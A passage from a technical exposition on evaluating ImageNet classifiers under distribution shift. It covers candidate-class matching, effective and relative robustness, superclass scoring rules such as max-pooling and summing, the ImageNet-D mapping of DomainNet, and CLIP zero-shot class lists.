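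The testbed has 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. Another 86 use some technique meant to improve robustness, such as training on distorted pictures, and 30 had much more training data than ImageNet provides. (These counts add up to 194, ten short of the total.) Most of the 213 tests are synthetic, chiefly image corruptions at several strengths. Seven are natural:

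| Kind of shift | Shifted test | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes |
| New pictures | ObjectNet | ImageNet, the 113 shared classes |
| New pictures | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, one frame per video | ImageNet, 30 broad classes |
| New pictures | YTBB-Robust, one frame per video | ImageNet, 24 broad classes |
| Small changes between frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of several frames | The single frames |
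| Small changes between frames | YTBB-Robust, worst of several frames | The single frames |
| Adversarial filtering | ImageNet-A | ImageNet, the same 200 classes |

The two video sets consist of neighbouring frames that look alike to people but that a classifier often labels differently. In the "worst frame" tests, a classifier gets credit only if it is right on the chosen frame and on every similar frame around it (up to 20).

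ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are not among the seven, though Taori and colleagues report results for both in an appendix. Later papers do not always use the same seven. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) also tests on seven natural shifts, but it counts each video set once and includes ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

### Which pictures and which candidates

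Class matching involves two choices: which pictures to score, and which classes the model may choose from. Write $K$ for the classes that a shifted test set shares with ImageNet, $D_K$ for the pictures with labels in $K$, and $C$ for the candidate list. If $s_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$ on picture $x$, then

$$\mathrm{acc}(K, C) = \frac{1}{|D_K|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_K} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{c \in C} s_c(x) = y\Big]$$

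Taori and colleagues computed the reference accuracy on only the ImageNet validation images whose classes also occur in the shifted set. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, they ignored each classifier's outputs for classes outside the shared set, so $C = K$.

The second choice can matter a great deal. Take ten invented pictures from a subset of 200 classes, and let one model label them twice, first with all 1,000 classes as candidates and then with the 200:

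| Pictures | Highest-scoring of the 1,000 classes | Highest-scoring of the 200 classes | Correct with 1,000 | Correct with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The true class | The true class | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | A class outside the subset | The true class | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | A wrong class | A wrong class | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 10 | | | 5 | 8 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, although the pictures and the model's scores are the same. Shortening the list this way can never lower accuracy, because if the true class has the highest score among all 1,000, it also has the highest score in any subset that contains it. The gain is the share of pictures for which only classes outside the subset had scored higher than the true class.

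An evaluator who shortens the list for one test set but not the other can therefore create or hide a drop. Suppose the same model gets 90% of ImageNet pictures of these classes right with the short list. The drop is 10 points (90% to 80%) if the evaluator uses the short list for both test sets, but it appears to be 40 points (90% to 50%) if the evaluator uses the full list for the shifted set.

For ImageNet-A, the short list also matches how the set was made, since its builders filtered the pictures with networks that could choose only among the 200 classes. But a short list hides some errors that would matter in use, because it removes the most tempting wrong answers, which a program choosing among all 1,000 classes could still pick. Accuracy with a restricted list is useful for comparing two sets of pictures, but it is usually higher than the model's accuracy would be with the full list.

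Chance accuracy also rises as the class list gets shorter, to about 0.9% with ObjectNet's 113 classes. This hardly matters for a model with 70% accuracy, but it does on ImageNet-A, where Wang, Jia and colleagues list 0.81% for a standard ResNet-50, barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

After matching, one model has several ImageNet accuracies. For example, the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy is 16 points higher on ImageNet-R's 200 classes than on all 1,000. The difference reflects both the change in pictures and the smaller number of candidate classes. Plots often label the matched score "class-subsampled". Shi and colleagues also use the term, but point out that the classes are not selected at random.

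Matching several shifted sets at once can leave few classes, because only those present in every set remain. If ObjectNet's 113 shared classes and ImageNet-R's 200 were independent random draws from ImageNet's 1,000, they would have about 23 in common. ImageNet-V2 has 230 pictures for 23 classes, so sampling error alone could move an accuracy of 70% by about six points either way. Neither list is random, so the true overlap may be larger or smaller, but matching across all the sets still leaves fewer pictures and more sampling error.

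The usual alternative is to match each shifted set to ImageNet separately. Wang, Jia and colleagues then average the accuracies on the shifted sets and compare that with the average accuracy on the corresponding ImageNet subsets. This keeps more images, but each set has a different selection of classes.

Selecting classes is enough only if each label in the shifted set corresponds to one ImageNet class. Each broad class in the video sets covers several ImageNet classes, so an evaluator has to pool their scores.

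### What happens when the list grows

An experimenter can measure how much accuracy depends on the list of candidate names by adding names while keeping the pictures the same. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this with CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. One version of CLIP classified the insect pictures with 81.2% accuracy when the five insect names were the only candidates. Adding the names from the other 19 groups lowered its accuracy on the same pictures to 57.0%.

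They repeated the test for every group and for two groupings of ImageNet classes. For the same version of CLIP, which uses the ViT-B/32 image encoder, the results were:

| Pictures | Candidates: own group only | Average as other groups are added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups of 5 classes | 78.0% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet, 13 groups of 20 classes | 80.8% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet, 17 groups of 4 classes | 78.0% | 75.0% |

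The last column understates the effect of the full list. Ren and colleagues added the groups one at a time, in 100 random orders, and averaged the accuracy over all the steps. Since added names can only lower accuracy on a fixed set of pictures, accuracy with the full list is lower than this average.

Accuracy depends on which class names are added as well as how many. CLIP's accuracy on flower pictures fell by only about half a point on average as the other groups were added, while its accuracy on medium-sized mammals fell by 21 points. The team also searched WordNet for the three nouns that would most reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" (the horse family) cut accuracy by 52.7 points.

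CLIP is sensitive to such additions because its scores are close together. On CIFAR-100, the median difference between a picture's similarity to its true class and to the highest-scoring wrong class was only 0.005, so a new class name can outscore the right one without fitting the picture very well.

These experiments do not directly estimate how much accuracy on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R would drop with the full class list. Each starts with the names of closely related classes and adds more distant ones. Replacing ImageNet-R's matched list with the full ImageNet list is closer to the reverse, because it brings back near neighbours, such as additional breeds of terrier. The effect on ImageNet-R could well be larger than the three points in the table.

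The list can also change how far one model leads another. With only the names of each CIFAR-100 group as candidates, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder led CLIP with a ResNet-101 encoder by 11.4 points, but its lead averaged 17.1 points as the list grew. Using the same list for both models makes the comparison fair, but the size of the lead still depends on which list the evaluator chose.

### How evaluation code handles the list

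Some current evaluation code ties the candidate list to the test set, which makes it easy to restrict the candidates to the test set's classes. CoreNet, a library for training neural networks (Apple, 2024), includes a shared component for ImageNet's shifted test sets that handles sets whose class names are a subset of ImageNet's. *wds_vtab-dmlab* (Hugging Face, 2023), a dataset prepared for the evaluation program CLIP Benchmark, comes with its own file of class names. It is unrelated to ImageNet, but the same arrangement lets a test set with 200 classes supply exactly 200 candidates.

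A matched comparison restricts both the shifted set and the ImageNet reference to the same classes, but published tables often restrict only the shifted set. For example, the CLIP Benchmark instructions for InternVL, a family of vision-language models, list 83.2% on ImageNet and 95.5% on ImageNet-R for the model InternVL-C, with no ImageNet score for ImageNet-R's 200 classes. Those 200 classes are much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000, so the higher score does not show that the model classifies cartoons and embroidery more accurately than photographs.

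The same table gives a "gap" of 0.8 points, which is the full ImageNet score minus an average of 82.4% over six test sets. This gap does not measure the model's loss of accuracy under distribution shift, because the average includes ImageNet itself and the reference score is not ImageNet accuracy on matched classes.

### Effective robustness

Even with matched classes, the size of the accuracy drop is an awkward measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. Ranking the models by shifted accuracy alone would make the second look more robust, when its advantage may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

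Their solution was to predict the shifted accuracy from the standard accuracy and count only what exceeds the prediction. The prediction comes from a baseline function $\beta$, which they obtained as follows:

1. Measure the accuracy of each standard model on the reference set and on the shifted set.
2. Transform every accuracy $p$ with the logit function, $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit a straight line to the transformed accuracies.
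4. Convert the line's predictions back into accuracies with the inverse function, expit.

If the line has slope $w$ and intercept $b$, the baseline is

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w \,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

and the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on the reference set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted set. An ordinary model should have a $\rho$ near zero.

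The logit is the logarithm of the odds, which here are the number of correct answers for each wrong one. It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. Recht and colleagues' model of image difficulty used the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution for much the same purpose.

With invented values of $w = 1$ and $b = -0.6$ for the line, a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of about 1.15 and a predicted logit of $1.15 - 0.6 = 0.55$ on the shifted set, which corresponds to 63.5% accuracy. If the model reaches 70% on the shifted set, its effective robustness is $70 - 63.5 = 6.5$ points. An ordinary model with 76% on ImageNet would lose 12.5 points, so this model closes about half of that gap.

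The same line predicts different drops for models of different accuracy:

| ImageNet accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.4% | 14.6 points |
| 76% | 63.5% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 points |

All three models would have an effective robustness of zero. The trend predicts the smaller drop at 90% for any model that accurate, so it is not evidence of special resistance to the shift. With this line, the first model in Taori and colleagues' example has a $\rho$ of 6.3 points and the second a $\rho$ of -7.2 points.

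The invented line is close to the measured one for ImageNet-V2 at this accuracy. Taori and colleagues report an effective robustness of -0.77 points for a standard ResNet-50 with 76.13% accuracy on ImageNet. Wang, Jia and colleagues list 62.70% on ImageNet-V2 for a ResNet-50 with the same ImageNet accuracy. Adding the 0.77 points gives a baseline of about 63.5%.

Effective robustness depends less on class matching than the raw accuracy drop does. If a short list of easy classes raises every model's reference accuracy in a regular way, the fitted line shifts too, and $\rho$ changes little. Taori and colleagues repeated their plots with accuracy on all of ImageNet as the reference and concluded that class subsampling had not skewed their results. $\rho$ stays stable as long as the short list affects the models similarly, which is more plausible for 204 ImageNet models than for a comparison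 between ImageNet models and zero-shot ones.

The standard models that set the baseline were all trained on ImageNet, so $\rho$ measures an advantage over ImageNet training. A single reference set can mislead for models trained on other data, and Shi and colleagues later proposed using several reference sets.

### Relative robustness

A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model less accurate. Suppose a technique takes the ordinary model above from 76% to 60% on ImageNet, and from 63.5% to 52% on the shifted set. The baseline for a model at 60% on ImageNet is 45.2%, so $\rho$ rises from zero to 6.8 points even though accuracy on the shifted set falls by 11.5 points.

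Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying a technique to $f$, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful technique should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive. In the example $\tau$ is -11.5.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarially perturbed images, had a similar result. On the worst-frame test of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points, meaning their predictions were steadier from frame to frame than their accuracy on single frames would suggest. But their average relative robustness was -8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on this test than the ordinary network. No model in the testbed combined large effective robustness with large relative robustness.

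Relative robustness compares a model with the original it was modified from. The choice of original is clear when a researcher changes how a ResNet-50 is trained, but CLIP is not a modified ImageNet classifier. Wang, Jia and colleagues compare each CLIP model with a standard ImageNet model that has the same type of image encoder. The two models differ in both training data and training method, so a positive $\tau$ does not show which difference helped.

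### How well the line fits

Effective robustness is only as reliable as its baseline, the line fitted to the standard models' accuracies. Taori and colleagues measured the fit with $r^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the standard models, $r^2$ was 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on those of YTBB-Robust. They attribute the poorer fit on YTBB-Robust to categories that match ImageNet's badly, and perhaps to the small size of the video sets (2,530 images in YTBB-Robust and 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust).

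The fit on ImageNet-V2 covers designs from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a much more accurate network from 2019. Years of better designs had raised accuracy on both test sets, but the models stayed on the same line. Earlier papers had often claimed robustness because accuracy on a shifted set went up, and Taori and colleagues found that higher ImageNet accuracy was enough to explain many of these gains.

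Although $r^2$ rounds to 1.00, the models still scatter slightly around the line. On ImageNet-V2, the standard networks GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 have a $\rho$ of 1.01 and -0.77 points. A single model one point above the line is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and several related models that are all above it are better evidence.

The plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bends sharply at the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy instead of following a straight line. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each further percentage point on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

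The bend comes from adversarial filtering, which pushed the ResNet-50's score close to zero. Weaker networks tend to fail on the same pictures. Stronger networks get some of them right, and because the filter left no easy pictures, their scores rise quickly from near zero. In Wang, Jia and colleagues' results, a ResNet-101 scores 2.70% on ImageNet-A, more than three times the ResNet-50's score, though the two have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.20% and 76.13%). This fits the idea that filtering lowered the score most for the network used as the filter.

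Taori and colleagues fitted two lines to the plot, one on each side of the ResNet-50's accuracy, because a single line would make strong models look robust just for being to the right of the bend. Measured against these two lines, the techniques meant to improve robustness had little effect on ImageNet-A.

Even with two lines, predictions on the steep part are imprecise. The reference accuracy comes from 10,000 validation images, and for a model at 92% its sampling error is about half a point either way. With a slope of eight, that error shifts the predicted ImageNet-A accuracy by about four points. Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their comparison because it behaves differently from the other sets.

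Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder shift, since later models closed this gap faster than the others. They point to a precedent in language processing. When SWAG, an adversarially filtered test of common-sense reasoning, was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later BERT, a new language model, scored 86%.

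### What improved effective robustness

Across the four tests with new pictures, the main models clearly above the line were ones with much more training data than ImageNet. Their advantage was small, and many models with extra data did not have it. On ImageNet-V2, for example:

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 classes of the full ImageNet collection | 76.2% | 2.09 points |
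| ResNeXt-101 (32x32d) | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 85.1% | 1.54 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million pictures collected by Google (JFT-300M) | 88.3% | 1.11 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | 79.2% | -0.23 points |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | The full ImageNet collection | 84.8% | -1.35 points |

The amount of training data alone cannot explain the differences in effective robustness. Two networks trained on Google's 300 million pictures fell on opposite sides of the line, as did two trained on the larger ImageNet collection. The networks also differ in design and training method, so we cannot isolate the cause from the table. Results are most consistent for the Instagram family, whose four networks all have an effective robustness between 1.26 and 1.59 points.

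Most of the drop remained even with the best of these gains. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, while an equally accurate ordinary model would lose 8.6.

To test whether the amount of training data alone affects robustness, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to one thirty-second. They also trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 of its classes and compared them on the 125 classes they shared. Less data lowered accuracy in both experiments, but the models stayed on the same line, so their effective robustness did not change.

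There are two ways to reconcile this with the gains from Instagram. A random part of ImageNet has the same kinds of pictures as the whole, so adding more of its pictures doesn't add variety. Or extra data may begin to help only once a model is close to its limit on the original test, which would require more pictures than ImageNet has. Taori and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their experiments do not distinguish between them. Their broader conclusion, that more diverse training data improves robustness, is therefore based on a pattern across existing models. They had not tested it by varying diversity itself.

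ImageNet-R is an exception to the rule that only more training data improved robustness. DeepAugment and AugMix, the two distortion methods that had raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R, gave it an effective robustness of 10.2 points there and -0.08 points on ImageNet-V2. One adversarially trained network reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so it also classified more renditions correctly than the network it came from.

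The largest value on ImageNet-R, 29.1 points, still came from a model with extra training data. Networks trained on Instagram pictures were among the best there, but Instagram also contains renditions. Taori and colleagues asked the team behind these networks how common such renditions were, but had no answer by publication. The networks may have trained on much the same kind of picture as the test contains or, if renditions were rare, learned to recognise them mostly from photographs, which would be a much stronger form of robustness.

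## Labels that do not correspond one to one

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R use ImageNet's own classes, so an evaluator can match them by limiting the candidate list to the classes in each test set. Many other datasets have their own labels. DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles from photographs to quick doodles, has the label "bird", while ImageNet has dozens of bird species and no class for birds in general. To test an ImageNet classifier on DomainNet, an evaluator has to decide which of the 1,000 outputs count as "bird" and how to combine their scores, and both decisions affect the measured accuracy.

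Labels can fail to match in several ways:

| How the other label relates to ImageNet | Example | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| It is broader | DomainNet's "bird" covers 39 ImageNet classes | Pool the scores of the 39 classes |
| It is narrower | A traffic-sign dataset has many kinds of sign, and ImageNet has one class for all of them | Merge the narrow labels or leave them out |
| It overlaps only in part | "Person" in YouTube-BB, a video dataset, has three ImageNet classes below it, one of them "scuba diver" | Pool the three, although most people fit none of them |
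| It has no counterpart | 181 of DomainNet's 345 labels | Leave them out |

A broad label that covers several ImageNet classes is a superclass, and the classes it covers are its members. Pooling works only for superclasses. It cannot help with labels narrower than an ImageNet class, because a single output for traffic signs cannot separate a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

### Superclasses in the two video sets

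The 2020 testbed includes two video sets with superclass labels, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, drew them from two larger collections of labelled video, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. Every label in those collections is an ancestor of some ImageNet classes in WordNet's hierarchy, so the team could take the ImageNet classes below a label as its members. The 30 labels of ImageNet-Vid cover 293 ImageNet classes, and the 22 labels of YouTube-BB cover 229. (Taori and colleagues count 24 labels in YTBB-Robust.)

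Taori and colleagues combined the scores by max-pooling. Each superclass gets the highest score among its members, and the model predicts the superclass with the highest score. The matched reference contains the 14,650 validation images from the 293 ImageNet classes grouped under ImageNet-Vid's labels.

WordNet matches some labels to ImageNet classes that cover them poorly. CLIP's developers gave the example of "person" in YouTube-BB, whose score is max-pooled from the ImageNet classes for a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver. If a frame shows someone cooking, all three outputs may be low, in which case the network predicts another label. The network may have learned a good deal about what people look like, but it has no output for people in general.

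The accuracies that Shankar and colleagues report suggest that the labels matter more in YTBB-Robust. They tested a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training, then trained it further on frames from each video collection with that collection's own labels:

| Test set | ImageNet training only | After training on the video collection |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5% | 80.8% |
| YTBB-Robust | 57.0% | 91.4% |

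On YTBB-Robust, even AlexNet reached 80.6% after further training on the new labels, above the best network trained only on ImageNet (65.2%). On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, AlexNet reached 57.3% after further training, below the best ImageNet-only network (77.6%). A bad mapping in YTBB-Robust would produce this pattern, because training on the new labels removes the need for a mapping. But the further training also adapted the networks to video frames, and YouTube-BB has about 250,000 training videos, compared with 4,000 in ImageNet-Vid. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the 34-point gain comes from the labels.

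YouTube-BB's labels were also incomplete. Each frame has a label for only one object, and reviewers had to add missing labels to 834 of the 2,030 frames they kept. Shankar and colleagues then counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of the frame's labels.

### Three rules for scoring a superclass

Let $M_k$ be the ImageNet classes that belong to superclass $k$, and let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to class $c$ for picture $x$, whose correct label is the superclass $y$. Evaluators have used three rules:

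- **Any member.** The answer is correct if the highest-scoring of all 1,000 classes belongs to $M_y$.
- **Max-pooling.** The prediction is $\arg\max_k \max_{c \in M_k} p_c(x)$.
- **Summing.** The prediction is $\arg\max_k \sum_{c \in M_k} p_c(x)$.

Suppose that a picture shows a dog and that a model gives a probability of 0.2 each to "whippet", "Italian greyhound" and "saluki". A rival class gets 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is spread thinly over everything else. The result depends on the rule and on whether the rival is a member of some other label in the test set:

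| Rule | The rival is a member of "horse" | The rival belongs to no label in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | Wrong | Wrong |
| Max-pooling | "Horse", wrong | "Dog", correct |
| Summing | "Dog", correct | "Dog", correct |

Max-pooling and the any-member rule give different results only if the highest-scoring class is unmapped, meaning that it belongs to no superclass. If the top class does belong to a superclass, that superclass also has the highest pooled score, so the two rules agree. If the top class is unmapped, the any-member rule counts an error, while max-pooling picks the superclass of the highest-scoring mapped class. Max-pooling accuracy is therefore never lower than any-member accuracy, provided that no ImageNet class belongs to two superclasses.

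Summing has the better justification in probability theory. A dog cannot be both a whippet and a saluki, so the probability that a picture shows a dog is the sum of the breeds' probabilities, if the model's probabilities are accurate and the list of breeds is complete. *Feedback Networks* (2016) and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) both use the sum.

 

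*Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) compares summing with the any-member rule and finds that summing gives higher accuracy.

Summing can also turn a correct answer into an error. For example, a model might give a picture of a horse a probability of 0.4 for the one horse class and 0.05 for each of ten dog breeds. The dog breeds sum to 0.5, so the prediction becomes "dog", whereas max-pooling correctly returns "horse".

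*Arbor* (2026), a method for training on a mixture of broad and specific labels, sets out when the sum is exact. Annotators might write "Dalmatian" for a Dalmatian but only "dog" for a rare hound, so a picture with the label "dog" is more likely to show a rare breed. If $q_c$ is the chance that a picture of class $c$ gets only the broad label $k$, then

$$P(\text{label } k \mid x) = \sum_{c \in M_k} q_c \, p_c(x)$$

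This is proportional to the plain sum for every set of probabilities only if $q_c$ is the same for all members. A test set that labels every dog "dog" meets this condition, because each $q_c$ is 1. The list of members may still be incomplete, as it is for "person". *Arbor* handles this in training by giving the superclass one extra class that holds the total probability of all members without a label of their own. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no output for these members.

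With CLIP, the result of summing class probabilities also depends on the constant that multiplies the similarities, although the ranking of single classes does not. For example, three dog breeds might each have a cosine similarity of 0.25, and another class 0.26. With the usual constant of 100, the other class is about 2.7 times as probable as each breed, so the three breeds together score higher. With a constant of 200, it is about 7.4 times as probable and scores higher than their sum. Max-pooling chooses the other class in both cases.

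Some evaluations are more lenient than all three rules. *Bridging the Gap Between Computational Photography and Visual Recognition* (2019) defines each superclass as a set of synsets and counts an answer as correct if any of them is among the model's top five predictions. It also reports a stricter measure that requires all the synsets to be in the top five, which is impossible for a superclass with more than five synsets.

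### Large superclasses have more chances

Under each of these rules, a superclass with many members has an advantage unrelated to recognising the picture. In Rusak and colleagues' mapping of DomainNet, described below, "dog" has 132 members and most labels have one. Suppose a model gets no information from a picture, so each ImageNet class is equally likely to be its top prediction. Under the any-member rule, the model would be right on 13.2% of dog pictures and on 0.1% of pictures whose label has one member. Max-pooling over the 463 mapped classes raises these figures to 28.5% and 0.2%. If the model instead gave every class the same probability, summing the probabilities within each label would return "dog" for every picture.

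Small superclasses have the opposite problem. "Person" has 3 of the 229 mapped classes in YouTube-BB, so a random guess among those classes would land on it 1.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a guess among the 22 labels.

Dividing each sum by the number of members would overcorrect. A model that assigns "whippet" a probability of 0.99 would then give "dog" a score of only 0.0075, lower than that of a single-member label with a probability of 0.01. Comparing models is safer than comparing labels, because the chances are uneven across labels but the same for every model under the same mapping.

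### How Rusak and colleagues mapped DomainNet

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, wanted to test ImageNet classifiers on more kinds of shift without retraining them. They found ImageNet counterparts for 164 of DomainNet's 345 labels and named the result ImageNet-D. The mapping took four steps:

1. They compared DomainNet's label names with the names in ImageNet's synsets.
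2. They corrected the matches by hand. Text matching had assigned DomainNet's "hot dog" to "dog". It had also missed the orangutan, because the synset "orangutan, orang, orangutang, Pongo pygmaeus" does not contain the word "monkey", so they added it to that label themselves.
3. Where ImageNet splits a concept, they accepted either class. Both "cellular telephone" and "dial phone" count as correct for a telephone.
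4. They ran a classifier on DomainNet's photographs, translated its predictions into DomainNet's labels, and tabulated them against the true labels in a confusion matrix. Most predictions were on the diagonal, where the two agree, which suggested that they had not forgotten any ImageNet classes.

The last step would catch a missing class that the classifier often predicts, but could miss one it seldom predicts.

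Of the 164 labels, 102 correspond to a single ImageNet class, 32 to two and 13 to three. Some labels are much broader, with 28 classes each for "monkey" and "snake", 39 for "bird" and 132 for "dog". ImageNet has only 120 dog breeds, so "dog" presumably includes some classes that are not breeds. The labels have 511 members in total, but the paper reports only 463 different ImageNet classes, so some classes seem to belong to more than one label. The any-member rule can accept such a class for either label, but under max-pooling the two labels would tie.

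Rusak and colleagues used the any-member rule. They had considered max-pooling over WordNet's hierarchy, as in the 2020 testbed, but decided to clean the mapping themselves after CLIP's developers criticised the testbed's mappings. That criticism concerns which classes belong to a label, so an evaluator could still apply max-pooling to a mapping cleaned by hand.

The choice of rule matters a great deal here, because unmapped classes often come first. For a standard ResNet-50, the published figures give a range for what max-pooling could have scored:

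| Style | Accuracy, any member | Pictures on which an unmapped class came first | Possible accuracy with max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 59.9% | 27.6% | 59.9% to 87.5% |
| Paintings | 34.9% | 42.4% | 34.9% to 77.3% |
| Sketches | 18.0% | 47.9% | 18.0% to 65.9% |
| Infographics | 10.4% | 74.6% | 10.4% to 85.0% |
| Quick doodles | 0.8% | 76.1% | 0.8% to 76.9% |

The two corresponding figures for clip art, the sixth style, are inconsistent with its overall error. The upper limits assume that the highest-ranked mapped class is correct whenever an unmapped class ranks first. This is unrealistic, especially for the doodles, where the network's accuracy is near chance even when a mapped class ranks first. Still, in each of the other five styles, more than half of the errors are predictions of unmapped classes.

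Some of those errors do not come from the scoring. Rusak and colleagues found that the network often labelled clip art and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". They interpret this as the network predicting the style of the picture instead of its subject. A scoring rule that ignores unmapped classes would hide some of this behaviour.

Broad labels also make the reference task easier. The ResNet-50's error on ImageNet is 23.9% with the usual 1,000 classes, but 12.1% on the mappable classes with DomainNet's labels, because confusing two species of bird no longer counts as an error. Its error on DomainNet's photographs is 40.1%, which is 28 points above the matched reference and 16 points above the ordinary ImageNet error.

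### Deciding which classes belong together

Max-pooling over WordNet assumes that the WordNet hierarchy groups classes sensibly. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) argues that the hierarchy is fundamentally unsuitable for grouping classes, because those that look alike or are closely related are often far apart in it, while very different classes can be close. The paper defines its own groups by appearance and meaning, including one for sharks and aquatic mammals.

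Such groups suit the paper's purpose, which is to decide whether an error is a near miss. They are less suitable for matching labels, since a whale should not count as correct for the label "shark". The classes in a group have to fit what the other dataset's annotators meant by the label, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones do. This paper's "snake" group has 17 classes, while the DomainNet mapping has 28 for "snake".

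An evaluator can also avoid a fixed mapping by giving partial credit. Sarvadevabhatla, Venkatraman and Babu (2016), in *'Part'ly first among equals*, tested ImageNet classifiers on 12 categories from PASCAL, another object dataset. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by the Wu-Palmer similarity between the predicted and true labels, which depends on how close the labels are in WordNet. Partial credit removes the manual work but relies on the same WordNet distances that the 2024 paper criticises. The resulting score is not an accuracy, so it cannot be compared directly with ImageNet accuracy.

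*Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method, which finds matching outputs without using their names. The method runs a fixed set of images through a classifier and records how strongly each output responds to each image. It then uses CLIP to measure how well a text such as "dog" fits the same images. If an output's responses follow the same pattern as the text's scores, the output probably stands for that concept.

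ProbeLog is a method for searching collections of poorly documented models. In text searches of 1,500 classifiers trained on subsets of ImageNet's classes, its top result was correct 43.8% of the time, far above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance. But a benchmark mapping with errors in more than half of its labels would be useless without manual checking. The method might still help by proposing candidates for a person to review.

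### Using the dataset's own names

A zero-shot classifier does not need a mapping, because the evaluator can build the classifier directly from the other dataset's labels. "Person" then has its own vector and no longer depends on the ImageNet classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers.

In 2021, CLIP's developers evaluated it on seven test sets using two kinds of classifier. The first was a single classifier made from ImageNet's 1,000 class names, with max-pooling where necessary. The second was a separate classifier for each test set, made from that set's own class names. The separate classifiers raised effective robustness by about 5 points on average.

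The gain from new class lists was concentrated in a few sets. ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A use ImageNet's classes, so their scores should change little. An average gain of 5 points over seven sets is a total of about 35 points, of which ObjectNet contributed 2.3. If scores stayed the same on the four sets that use ImageNet's classes, the two video sets gained an average of about 16 points.

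The 2.3-point improvement on ObjectNet surprised CLIP's developers, because ObjectNet's creators had designed it to overlap closely with ImageNet. Evaluators usually describe the overlap as 113 shared classes, but a shared class can have different names in the two datasets. An ObjectNet label may also have more than one ImageNet counterpart, since CLIP's developers mention pooling ImageNet classes "when necessary". The improvement therefore combines the effect of better wording with the effect of avoiding pooling.

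### CHiLS: predicting subclasses and mapping them back

The results on the video sets might suggest that a dataset's own broad labels are always the better choice for CLIP. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, found the opposite when the list of subclasses is good. Their method, short for Classification with Hierarchical Label Sets, works as follows:

1. For each broad label, list its subclasses, either from a known hierarchy or by asking the language model GPT-3 for ten types of the thing.
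2. Run ordinary zero-shot classification with all the subclasses as candidates.
3. Run it again with only the broad labels as candidates.
4. Multiply each subclass's probability by the probability of its broad label, and output the broad label of the subclass with the highest product.

If $s$ is a subclass and $k(s)$ its broad label, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = k\Big(\arg\max_s \; p_{\text{sub}}(s \mid x)\; p_{\text{super}}(k(s) \mid x)\Big)$$

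Without the multiplication by the broad labels' probabilities, this method is max-pooling over outputs made from text. The multiplication is meant to limit the damage from a bad list of subclasses.

The results for CLIP's largest model show how much depends on the list:

| Dataset | Broad labels only | CHiLS, known subclasses | CHiLS, subclasses from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 (groups of ImageNet classes) | 91.1% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
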